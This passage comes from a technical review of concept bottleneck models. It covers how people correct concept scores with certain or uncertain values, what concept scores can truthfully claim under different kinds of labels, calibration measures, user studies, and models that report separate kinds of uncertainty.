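Another response to an incomplete concept list is to lengthen it. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) does this without human labels. It starts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another model's internal numbers as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the same internal numbers and adds features to the bottleneck one by one, choosing those that best account for the remaining differences from that classifier. An automated system names the selected features afterwards.

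Stammer and colleagues compared binary features, which are present or absent, with continuous ones. The accuracy columns show the difference from the ordinary classifier in percentage points.

| Dataset | Features, binary | Features, continuous | Accuracy, binary | Accuracy, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 varied classes) | 90 | 34 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 (breeds) | 89 | 37 | +0.3 | −1.8 |
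| Machines-15 | 141 | 110 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 79 | 76 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 335 | 166 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 465 | 447 | −4.6 | −2.2 |

Binary bottlenecks needed more features than continuous ones on every dataset, from 4 percent more on Mixed-20 to 2.6 times as many on Imagenette. With these extra features, their accuracy was never more than 2.4 points below that of the continuous bottlenecks, and it was higher on the dog breeds. Additional yes-or-no features can evidently replace much of the information in a graded score.

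Stammer and colleagues also measured the similarity of the image regions that most strongly activate each feature. Continuous features were more consistent on four datasets and binary ones on two, mostly by small margins, so neither kind is clearly easier to name. They remark that discrete activations can reduce leakage, but the comparison does not test this. Both leakage measures described above require a true label for each concept, but these features have only names that the automated system assigned based on what activates them. On the flowers dataset, a person would have to check 335 names for the binary model and 166 for the continuous one.

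## Correcting concept scores with certain and uncertain values

When a person overrides a concept score, the class predictor recalculates its answer using the person's value, while all other scores stay the same. Espinosa Zarlenga defines this intervention for any value from 0 to 1, so it covers both a certain 1 and an uncertain 0.7. The software converts the value to the kind of number the class predictor reads before substituting it.

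### The scale of a replacement value

The conversion matters because class predictors take different kinds of numbers as input. In the knee model by Koh and colleagues, the scores are standardised grades, so a radiologist's grade on the same scale can replace them directly. The independently trained bird model's class predictor was trained on zeros and ones, so it can accept a 1. The sequential and joint bird models pass logits to the class predictor, so entering 1 for "present" or 0 for "absent" would be a mistake, because those logits correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.5.

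No finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1, so Koh and colleagues had to choose a large one. If a concept is present, they set its logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training photographs. If it is absent, they use the 5th percentile. They describe this choice as ad hoc, and it is weakest for rare concepts. They kept concepts present in as few as 10 of the 200 species, or about 5 percent of the photographs. For a concept that rare, the 95th percentile lies roughly at the border between photographs with and without it, so correcting the concept to "present" may give the class predictor a logit that only weakly indicates its presence.

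An uncertain answer has no obvious place on this scale. Suppose a concept's 5th percentile is −6 and its 95th is 2. A probability of 0.7 has a logit of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, but going 70 percent of the way from −6 to 2 gives −0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.40.

Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model whose class predictor takes probabilities as input, so a value entered by a person needs no conversion. Corrections worked better in this model, but before any corrections it misclassified the species in 22.4 percent of cases, compared with 19.9 percent for the joint model whose predictor takes logits.

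The paper describes the correction of hidden concepts inconsistently. In the main text, the correction replaces a score only if the photograph shows the concept, so a hidden tail keeps the model's own score. In the appendix, the correction sets every hidden concept to 0, whatever the species label. Suppose the model scores a hidden forked tail at 0.9 and the class predictor gives that concept a weight of 4. The concept then adds 3.6 to the total for a fork-tailed species under the first procedure and nothing under the second.

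With perfect answers, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error on the knees from over 0.4 severity levels to about 0.3. The exception was a joint model trained with very little weight on the concept labels, which became slightly less accurate when Koh and colleagues corrected it.

### One doubtful concept and three species

Three invented species have scarlet, rusty and black wings, respectively. A linear class predictor gives each species a total that depends on r, the value for "red wing", with the other concepts held fixed.

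| Value entered for "red wing" | Scarlet: 6r | Rusty: 3r + 2.4 | Black: 4.2 | Predicted species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.2 | Scarlet |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 | Rusty |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | Black |
| 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 4.2 | Black |

If 0.7 measures how red the wing is, "rusty" is a sensible prediction. But suppose the wing is in shadow, and the person enters 0.7 because they think there is a 70 percent chance that it is scarlet and a 30 percent chance that it is black. The model still predicts "rusty", the one species the person has ruled out. Either a yes or a no would have avoided that prediction.

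One can avoid this by running the class predictor twice, once with 1 and once with 0, and averaging the results with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The softmax function converts the totals to probabilities, giving scarlet 58 percent if the answer is yes and 1 percent if it is no. The weighted average is 41 percent for scarlet, 32 for black and 27 for rusty. Entering 0.7 directly gives 40 percent for rusty and 30 for each of the others.

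### Simulated doubt in digit sums and chest x-rays

In 2023, Collins and colleagues tested what happens when people use uncertain values to correct a model's concept scores. They present most of the results as curves and heat maps, which show the direction of the effects more clearly than their size.

The first dataset, UMNIST, contains sets of ten handwritten digits, each a zero or a one. The task is to count the ones, and each concept records whether a particular digit is a one. A parameter δ sets the uncertainty. The label is a random number between 0 and δ for a zero, and between 1 − δ and 1 for a one. Each digit is also blended with an image of the opposite digit to match its label, so an image labeled 0.3 is 30 percent one and 70 percent zero.

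CBMs and CEMs trained on certain labels benefited much less from corrections with uncertain values, even at low δ. The drop in benefit was especially large for CEMs at δ = 0.6. This may be because uncertain values change the sum of the concepts. At δ = 0.4, the labels for ones average 0.8 and those for zeros 0.2, so a set with eight ones and two zeros adds up to about 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.8. A class predictor that has learned to count ones will tend to predict 7 instead of 8.

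However, no information about the digits is lost at this level. When δ is below 0.5, every 0 has a label below 0.5 and every 1 has a label above 0.5, so rounding would recover the correct digits. The models failed because they had not learned to use such values. At δ = 0.6, a sixth of the labels fall on the wrong side of 0.5, so some information is lost.

After correction of half the concepts, CEMs trained on soft labels at δ = 0.2 or 0.4 handled test values at δ = 0.4 or 0.6 better than a CEM trained on certain labels, even when the training and test levels differed. But training on labels that were too soft made the models worse. At δ = 0.9, about 44 percent of the labels are on the wrong side of 0.5 and the images are blended to match, so the model has little to learn from.

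Collins and colleagues also gave the models only half of the concepts. Corrections then lowered the CBM's accuracy even when the values were certain, and uncertain values lowered it further. A likely reason is that the scores for the named digits had to carry information about the unnamed ones, known as leakage, and a correction erases that information. CEMs were less affected.

The chest x-ray experiment used the model that predicts "No Finding" from 13 other CheXpert observations. Collins and colleagues softened the labels as they had for the digits and measured AUC as they corrected more observations. Similarly, corrections helped less as the uncertainty grew, and training with moderate uncertainty recovered part of the benefit.

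### What number to enter for "probably"

For the bird photographs, Collins and colleagues used the original CUB workers' confidence marks and varied the number that stands for "probably". At 0.7, for example, the colour the worker picked gets 0.7 and each other colour gets 0.3. At 0.5, all the colours get the same value, so the worker's answer gives the model no information about the colour. With a CEM trained on hard labels, the choice of number sometimes changed the accuracy of the corrected model dramatically.

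The experiments compared two ways of choosing which concept to correct next. One chooses at random, and the other, called Skyline, tries every remaining correction and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the true species. Skyline can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the true species, but it shows roughly how much the corrections could achieve. The number chosen to represent "probably" affected the results under both methods.

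Uncertainty can be spread over every option in the group, as in the coding above (broad uncertainty), or only over the plausible options, with the rest left at 0 (narrow uncertainty). Broad uncertainty made corrections substantially less useful. Collins and colleagues suggest that it makes people appear less certain than they are. It also supports species with features that nobody thought the bird had.

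The third comparison was between uncertainty from individual labels, which come from the worker who saw the photograph, and uncertainty from pooled labels, which combine all workers' soft answers for a species. Correcting with pooled labels gave markedly higher accuracy. Training on pooled soft labels also helped in the hardest case, where the corrections were individual and broad, and a moderate level of softness again worked best.

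A pooled row of labels describes the species, so entering it gradually reveals the species to the model. This makes it hard to attribute the advantage of pooled corrections to better knowledge of the bird in the photograph. The same problem affects most tests of corrections on CUB. Park and colleagues report 99.8 percent accuracy after correcting every concept with species labels in a model trained without added errors. In the CUB audit, workers' labels for individual photographs identified at most 37.5 percent of the birds, so accuracy should be much lower than 99.8 percent when someone enters only what a photograph shows.

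### Corrections from CUB-S

Collins and colleagues also used the probabilities from CUB-S to correct CEMs trained on certain labels and CEMs trained on pooled soft labels. For both kinds of model, the first few corrections under Skyline raised accuracy quickly, but the last ones lowered it. The colour of the upperparts was often among the last concepts chosen, so the participants' answers about it helped least or reduced accuracy. Training on soft labels made the drop in accuracy smaller but did not eliminate it, and ordinary CBMs did worse than CEMs.

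Two causes are mixed here: some participants were wrong or badly calibrated, and the models had not been trained on values such as 0.35. Rerunning the test with the same answers rounded to 0 or 1 would help separate the causes, but Collins and colleagues do not report doing this.

### Corrections from people who make mistakes

Later work has mostly studied wrong answers instead of uncertain ones. Park and colleagues deliberately entered wrong values and found that a few mistakes hardly affected models trained on clean labels but caused large additional losses in models trained on labels with random errors. Correct answers greatly raised the accuracy of the models trained on labels with errors, but did not fully make up for those errors. With every concept corrected, accuracy was 99.8 percent without label errors, 95.7 percent with 20 percent of the labels flipped, and 53.1 percent with 40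 percent flipped.

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) adds an output for each concept that lets the model ask a person instead of predicting the concept itself. A wrong answer from either the model or the person adds 1 to the loss, and asking adds λ. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss only if the person's chance of error plus λ is below the model's chance of error.

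On CUB, Pugnana and colleagues simulated human answers whose errors depended on the workers' confidence marks. Handing over concepts to these simulated humans did not improve species classification. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9 percent, so a person would need an average error rate below about 5 percent to do better. This comparison favours the model because the reference labels describe the species, so a worker who correctly reports that a particular bird lacks its species' usual red patch is counted as wrong.

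Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoid this problem by using artificial pictures of robots, for which every concept value is known. The task is to tell two types of robot apart. The table shows a CBM's accuracy, in percent, before and after correcting every concept it was uncertain about. The corrections are hard values from three sources.

| Concepts used | No corrections | Perfect answers | Simulated expert, 80% accurate | Language model |
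|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that define the robot types | 84.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Those annotators would list from a sample | 77.6 | 85.7 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 53.3 |

With the defining concepts, the expert raised accuracy to 88.6 percent by correcting at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0 percent by correcting every uncertain concept. The additional corrections presumably replaced scores that were right more often than the expert was. Like the expert, the language model was about 80 percent accurate, but it helped much less because its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correction.

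In the last row, perfect answers lowered accuracy by 18 points. Skirzyński and colleagues then "corrected" each model with its own scores rounded at 0.5, which leaves every yes or no unchanged. Accuracy fell by a similar amount for all the automatically made concept sets. The models had relied on information in the unrounded scores, which a hard value erases even when the person's answer is correct. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also finds that correcting several concepts can increase an ordinary CBM's error, and attributes this to leakage.

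### Sliders and switches in user studies

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve dermatology doctors and trainees each diagnosed ten skin images and could adjust each concept's value with a slider from 0 to 1. Seven of them made 93 changes in total, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. The concept values mostly became more accurate or stayed about as accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Participants who used the sliders were right in 78.6 percent of cases and the others in 78.0 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

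Slider values in the middle are ambiguous. Furby and colleagues count a single move to within 0.1 of either end as a correction and any other change as an adjustment, whether the person was expressing doubt or testing how the model reacts. Almost half of the doctors' changes were adjustments. A second study, of blackjack players, used sliders even for facts such as whether the dealer's card is worth 10.

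Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, criticise sliders for yes-or-no facts because intermediate values are hard to interpret. They used switches instead in two studies with 705 participants in total. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using fuzzy concepts such as "time pressure". The other told two species of sparrow apart by their visible features. For the sparrows, the researchers chose only photographs that show all six concepts and checked the labels by hand. The model was right for eight in ten items.

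| Participants' accuracy | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the model | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer shown | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts shown | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts shown, concepts editable | 83% | 83% |
| Editable concepts, items with at least one change | 82% | 88% |
| Editable concepts, items with no change | 83% | 79% |

Participants changed wrong concept values more often than right ones, 22 versus 9 percent of the time for the emails and 33 versus 5 percent for the sparrows. Changes were associated with better answers only for the sparrows. Clear concepts may explain this, but the sparrow task was also less familiar, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of clear concepts. Participants also chose when to make changes, and about a third never made any. For the sparrows, Bogani and colleagues found that participants who used the switches reached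 86 percent accuracy, significantly more than people who saw only the model's answer.

### Yes-or-no answers or probabilities

If people can only enter yes or no, their doubt is missing from both the model's input and the corrected explanation. In the shadowed wing example, a person who is 70 percent sure and enters 1 gets the same 58 percent probability for scarlet as a person who is certain. Entering 0.7 records the doubt but changes the model's prediction to "rusty". Averaging the predictions for yes and no keeps scarlet as the top prediction and lowers its probability to 41 percent.

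Averaging over combinations of concept values suits class predictors that learned from zeros and ones, and it resembles what Havasi and colleagues do when their model draws many lists of hard concepts. Ten uncertain concepts have 1,024 combinations, but a random sample is enough if it excludes impossible ones, such as both fur and scales.

The 2023 experiments make soft answers look somewhat worse than they are. In the digit and x-ray simulations, the certain corrections were always right, whereas an unsure person who must choose is sometimes wrong. A fair test would compare a person's probabilities with the same person's forced guesses, but neither user study did this. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that people should enter probabilities only into a model trained on moderately soft labels that have the same meaning as those probabilities.

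With a switch, a person can mark a concept as present or absent, or leave the model's score alone. Leaving it alone is often best when a feature is out of view. If the model gives a hidden forked tail 0.9 and the person enters 0.5 because they cannot see it, the correction discards whatever evidence the model had. However, the model's score may be only a guess based on the species, and an interface with switches would need a separate "cannot see" button to distinguish unchecked scores from those the person has checked.

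## What an explanation can truthfully say under each kind of label

People who read an explanation without correcting it also need to know what its numbers mean. In the invented species, four birds in ten, all male, have a red patch covering a fifth of the wing. A photograph shows a bird of this species facing the camera with its wings hidden behind a branch, and nothing else in the picture reveals its sex. Suppose several models each learned "red wing" from a different kind of label, and each outputs the average label for photographs like this one.

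With class-level hard labels, the score is 0, because most birds of the species have no red on the wing. An accurate explanation would be "This looks like a species that usually has no red on the wing." The shorter explanation "no red wing" would be false for four in ten birds of this species.

With image-level hard labels, the score for a photograph in which the wing is hidden depends on how annotators label such photographs. If they mark "red wing" in one in ten of them, the score is 0.1, and the explanation can truthfully say, "An annotator would probably not mark a red wing here." The reader cannot tell from the score that it is low because the wing is hidden.

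An annotator share has a similar problem. If three in ten annotators guess that the hidden wing is red, the score is 0.3, and one can say that about three in ten people would call the wing red. But the score describes people's guesses and can differ from the share of birds with red wings, which here is 0.4.

A degree rating is even worse when the wing is hidden, because annotators cannot rate what they cannot see. A model that infers the rating from the species would output the species average, 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. But "The wing is 8 percent red" is false for every bird of this species, because each has either a fifth of its wing red or none of it. The explanation should omit the rating when the wing is hidden, and for that the model needs a separate signal for visibility.

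Three-valued labels include "not visible" as a value. A model trained on them can give "not visible" a probability of 0.95, which supports the sentence "The wing is out of view."

In CUB, a bird photographed from behind can carry the label "striped breast". Bogani and colleagues avoided such photographs because people might be confused about how the model had found the stripes, but a model in ordinary use has to handle whatever photographs people give it.

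### What a score of 0.9 means

The next table assumes a different photograph, in which the wing is visible and the score for "red wing" is 0.9. Every row except the last also assumes that the scores match the average labels.

| Labels used in training | What 0.9 means | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level hard | Nine in ten similar photographs show species with the label 1 | "This is probably a species that usually has red wings" | "This bird's wing is red" |
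| Image-level hard, one annotator each | Annotators marked a red wing in nine in ten similar photographs | "An annotator would probably call this wing red" | "The wing is very red" |
| Annotator share | On average, nine in ten annotators say yes to similar photographs | "Most people would call this wing red" | "Nine tenths of the wing is red" |
| Degree rating | The average rated extent of red is 0.9 | "About nine tenths of the wing is red" | "The model is 90 percent sure that the wing is red" |
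| Three-valued | Nine in ten similar photographs have the label "visible and red" | "The photograph probably shows a red wing" | "Nine in ten birds like this have red wings" |
| Image-text similarity, rescaled | The similarity is nine tenths of the way from the lowest to the highest in training | "The photograph is close to the words 'red wing' by this measure" | "The wing is probably red" |

Single votes and annotator shares lead to the same ideal score, so an explanation can make the same claim about people with either kind of label. Majority votes don't support that claim because they don't preserve the share of people who say yes.

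Low scores can also be ambiguous. With three-valued labels, a score of 0.05 for "visible and red" could accompany a score of 0.90 for either "visible and not red" or "not visible". The explanation can say "The wing is probably not red" only when "visible and not red" has the high score.

### Checking a score before showing it

The sentences in the table can be false if the scores are badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to photographs in which 60 percent of annotators see a red wing. "Nine in ten people would call this wing red" is then false, even if the model identifies species well. To check calibration, we can take photographs the model did not train on, group them by score, and compare each group's average score with its average label. The labels must measure the quantity in the sentence, which is the share of annotators who said yes for a sentence about annotators, and the rating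 for a sentence about degree.

Measuring calibration against majority votes can make an accurate model look bad. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) considers a classifier that perfectly predicts the distribution of people's answers. Suppose 70 percent of annotators say yes to each of 100 photographs and the model scores each one 0.7. The majority answer is always yes, so against majority votes the model is always right but only 70 percent confident, a calibration error of 0.3. To remove this error, the model would have to score every photograph 1.0, which would misstate how many people say yes. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) proposes a calibration measure for labels that are themselves probabilities.

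Grouping can also hide errors. Suppose 50 photographs score 0.6 and annotators marked 40 of them red, while another 50 score 0.8 and annotators marked only 30 red. If all 100 fall into one group, the average score and the average label are both 0.7, and the error appears to be zero. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, avoid groups by sorting the n examples from the lowest score to the highest and calculating a running total:

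Cₖ = (1/n) × sum of (label − score) over the first k examples.

In this example the total reaches (40 − 30)/100 = 0.10 after the first 50 photographs and returns to 0 after the rest. The calibration error is the difference between the highest and lowest totals, here 0.10.

Debole and colleagues applied this measure to the concept scores of several models. The table gives their results on CUB, along with the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

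| Model | Source of concept labels or scores | Concept AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | Labels for all training images | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Language in a Bottle | CLIP similarities | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP similarities | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| VLG-CBM | An object detector | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian-process model | Labels for 340 images | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The standard CBM puts the scores in nearly the right order, but their values are far off. Almost all of the error is in one direction, and the scores must be too high, because only 20 percent of the labels are 1 and the scores could be at most 0.20 too low on average. The average score would then be about 0.52. A reader who took these scores for probabilities would expect a typical bird to have about 58 of the 112 concepts instead of 22. Since the order is good, a correction curve fitted on separate photographs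 could probably remove much of the error.

The 0.80 for Language in a Bottle is less surprising, because a similarity between two vectors is not a probability. The figure is still a good reason not to show such similarities as percentages.

The Gaussian-process model, which Debole and colleagues developed, predicts each concept from nearby labelled examples in CLIP's vector space and becomes less certain further away from them. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP vectors with the same number of labelled images had an error of 0.23, so a small set of human labels does not explain the improvement by itself. However, the CUB labels in this test appear to be the species-level ones, since the number of concepts and the share of positives match those of the species-level set. Good calibration against species-level labels supports statements about the species, but not about the wing in the picture.

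A model can also be calibrated overall but wrong for the cases a reader cares about. Suppose 100 photographs all score 0.4 for red, and annotators marked red in 30 of the 50 with a visible wing and 10 of the 50 with a hidden one. The overall share is 0.4, but the right values are 0.6 for visible wings and 0.2 for hidden ones. Calibration is therefore worth checking separately for each concept, and for visible and hidden parts. This takes a fair amount of data, because even among 100 photographs that score 0.9, chance alone can move the observed share by about six points either way.

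A number must be calibrated to be truthful, but calibration alone does not make it informative. For example, a model that gave every photograph the average label would be perfectly calibrated, but readers would learn nothing from its output about any particular bird.

### How people use concept explanations

*UFO* assumes that people reason more easily with binary concepts than with continuous ones, but does not test this on people. It measures how closely explanations match a model's outputs. For a model that sorts scenes into 16 groups, the average distance from the model's outputs was 2.95 with binary concept values, 2.54 with probabilities and 1.26 with unrestricted values. These versions differ in more than rounding, because the binary one used annotators' labels and the others used values computed from the model's own features.

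*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* makes a similar claim, that people recognise categories by the presence or absence of salient concepts, and cites prototype theory in support. But that theory is best known for the idea that category membership comes in degrees (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin), so it doesn't clearly favour binary values. The paper's own display is also graded, with a coloured bar for the gap between each concept score and the 0 or 1 expected for the class. If the class should have red wings and the score is 0.7, the bar shows 0.3 of "uncertainty". Calling the gap uncertainty is fair if the labels were yes-or-no, but if they rated redness, the gap would only mean that the wing is less than fully red.

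No study seems to have shown some people binary values and others graded values for the same concepts and compared how well the two groups did. Existing studies address related questions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle by recruiting 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showing each of them ten photographs. Some participants marked each of 8, 16 or 32 concepts as present or absent, and the software used their answers to calculate explanation scores for four possible scene types. Others saw example images for each scene type instead. The last column shows how often participants' answers or guesses matched the model's prediction. Random guessing would match it 25 percent of the time.

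| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Matched the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | Not applicable | 60.0% |

If the groups were equal, each had about 31 people. The standard deviation of individual results was 22 to 30 points, so the fall in recognition is probably real, but the differences in the last column are too small to interpret. Participants missed more than a quarter of the concepts present even with a list of eight, so yes-or-no questions are not always easy. When participants were told how often each explanation length gave the right prediction and could choose a length, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6 percent chose 64, which is still fewer than the 112 in CUB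 explanations.

In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) asked whether people notice imprecise concepts. Thirty-three participants rated the performance of a simulated AI, from 0 to 100, at judging whether people near railway tracks were in danger. For each of 60 scenes, the AI's "concept" was a set of five image snippets that supposedly showed what it had recognised.

| Snippets shown for a person walking on the tracks | Mean rating over all scenes |
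|---|---|
| Precise: people walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalised: people doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action: people standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation: people walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant: people in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Participants strongly penalised snippets that got the relation to the tracks wrong. They also preferred precise snippets to generalised ones, but rated a reasonable generalisation no higher than a consistent mistake about the action. Whether they agreed with the AI's decision affected their ratings at least as much as the concept did. They rated the AI 44.3 with irrelevant snippets when they agreed that a scene was dangerous, compared with 40.7 with precise snippets when they disagreed with a verdict of "dangerous".

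This suggests that readers may overlook a mismatch between a concept and a photograph if they think it unimportant or if the final answer looks right. They could easily miss a species-level label for a wing that is hidden in the photograph. But the evidence is indirect, because Müller's participants saw pictures, not named concepts with scores.

Readers also disagree about which explanations are useful. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) showed people, mostly students, an image with explanations from two CBMs and asked whether the first was better, the second was better, or they tied. Three people judged each of 900 pairs. All three agreed on 31.4 percent of the pairs, only two agreed on 56.4 percent, and all three gave different answers on 12.1 percent. If they had answered at random, all three would have agreed on 11 percent.

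Each of these explanations listed up to five concepts with their contributions, calculated as score times weight and rescaled to add up to 1. Contributions of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 become 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and so do contributions a hundred times smaller. A 0.4 for "red wing" is therefore only that concept's share of the listed contributions, but it could easily be misread as how red the wing is or how likely it is to be red.

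Binary displays can help people catch a model's mistakes. Bogani and colleagues showed each concept as a blue box if the model had detected it and a grey box if it had not. When the model misclassified an email, participants who saw these boxes but could not change them answered correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the model's answer. There was no significant difference for the sparrows. Furby and colleagues used sliders with graded values, but their tasks and participants differed too much to compare the sliders with the boxes. A direct test would randomly assign people to see the same scores as boxes, numbers or words, then measure their accuracy and ask what they think the display means.

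### Models that report separate kinds of doubt

A single score can also combine several reasons for doubt. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, published in April 2026, gives the example of a restaurant review containing the sentence "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model might score "positive about service" at 0.6 because its training data included few sentences like this, or because people would disagree about what the writer meant. More training data could reduce the first kind of doubt but would not settle what the writer meant.

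The paper's model, CREDENCE, turns a review into a vector and passes it to five small prediction heads, each of which estimates a probability for every concept. The heads are designed differently so that their estimates are likely to differ on unfamiliar text. If their estimates for one concept are 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78, CREDENCE reports the interval from 0.62 to 0.78 and uses the average, 0.70, to make its prediction. The variance between the heads, here 0.0032, measures the model's uncertainty. A separate output, trained on annotators' disagreement, estimates how ambiguous the text is.

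The interval from 0.62 to 0.78 runs from the lowest estimate to the highest and is not a confidence interval. Adding heads can only widen it, and the true share of annotators may lie outside it. Because the heads learn from the same labels, a consistent labelling error can also produce a narrow interval around a wrong value.

The main test used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Annotators could answer "unknown", and did in 52.2 percent of cases. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and its errors in predicting the review's rating, and between the model's estimate of ambiguity and the share of annotators who answered "unknown".

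| Model | Correlation with errors | Correlation with "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.121 | 0.298 |
| Ensemble of five CBMs | 0.189 | 0.356 |
| CREDENCE without the ambiguity output | 0.285 | 0.356 |
| CREDENCE with an ambiguity output that learns from prediction errors | 0.279 | 0.523 |
| CREDENCE | 0.287 | 0.785 |

CREDENCE's ambiguity output was trained on "unknown" answers and the baselines were not, so the gap between 0.356 and 0.785 is not a fair comparison of designs. Without that output, CREDENCE does no better on this measure than the ensemble. The result does support the paper's more modest point that a model needs examples of human disagreement to predict it well.

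"Unknown" may not mean disagreement here, either. The share of "unknown" answers rises from 25.0 percent for food to 75.8 percent for noise, probably because many reviews never mention noise. Such a review leaves the information out, like a photograph with the wing out of frame, rather than being ambiguous about it, so the output may mainly detect missing information. That would still be useful, because an explanation could then truthfully say, "The review does not say how noisy the restaurant is." On two other datasets, where annotators judged emotions and hate speech, the highest correlations with disagreement were only 0.198 and 0.463.

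The correlation of 0.287 with errors is stronger than the baselines' but weak, so many errors must come with narrow intervals. The paper still proposes splitting the two signals at their medians and using them to decide what to do with each review.

| Heads | Estimated ambiguity | Accuracy | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Low | 78.8% | Automate |
| Disagree | Low | 56.6% | Collect more training data |
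| Agree | High | 85.7% | Send to a person |
| Disagree | High | 65.3% | Decline to answer |

Under this scheme, people would check the cases that the model gets right most often. One of them is the one-word review "Disappointing," which is plainly negative but doesn't mention the food or the service. Doubt about the concepts is therefore not always a reason to doubt the answer, and an explanation should state the two kinds of doubt separately.

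The paper also reports that correcting the five most ambiguous concepts raised accuracy on CEBaB by 18.7 points, compared with 6.4 points for correcting the five on which the heads disagreed most. But CEBaB has only four concepts, so it is unclear how the two selections could have differed.

The Gaussian-process model described above also gives an average and a measure of uncertainty for each concept. Debole and colleagues used the uncertainty to decide which concepts people should label next. With CLIP vectors, this improved concept predictions slightly over random selection on all four datasets. With vectors from another image model, DINO, it made no difference on one dataset and gave slightly worse predictions on the other three. It is therefore unclear whether the uncertainty helps in choosing what to label, even though the scores are well calibrated.

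### Showing doubt without adding more numbers

An explanation that gave a score, the two ends of an interval and an ambiguity estimate for each of CUB's 112 concepts would contain 448 numbers for one bird. People already struggle with 32 yes-or-no concepts, so it is reasonable to object that the extra numbers would make the explanation more accurate but less useful.

But a model can compute these values without displaying them all. Words can often replace them, as in "The wing is out of view" or "People disagree about whether this colour is red." A reader could respond to the first by finding another photograph and to the second by deciding what counts as red. A vaguer word like "probably" is still ambiguous, since it had no fixed value when CUB's annotators used it and readers may not agree on one either. A display could define it, for example as a calibrated score between 0.7 and 0.9, but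 none of the user studies above tested this.

Another option is to mention doubt only when it could change the answer. Suppose a linear class predictor gives one species a total of 6r + 1, where r is the value for "red wing", and gives the only other species 3.5. If r is a degree of redness between 0.6 and 0.8, the first species gets between 4.6 and 5.8 and wins either way, so the explanation can leave the doubt out. If r could be as low as 0.3, the total could fall to 2.8, and the explanation should mention the doubt. When r is the probability of a yes-or-no concept, the values to try are 0 and 1, because the wing is either red or not. The first species then gets 1 or 7, so the doubt could change the answer even if all five heads predict a probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

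*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* describes a model that expresses uncertainty in its answer by listing every class whose ideal concepts are close enough to the predicted scores. Like Li and Huai's method, it uses calibration images to set the cut-off, so that the list contains the right class at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. The list may contain one species for a clear photograph, several for an unclear one, and none for an image unlike any class.

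An explanation can leave out doubt that does not affect the answer only if its readers want just the answer. A radiologist may care about a possible bone spur even if it does not change the arthritis grade. Readers may also assume that a concept shown without a warning is certain, so the display has to include the rule for when warnings appear.
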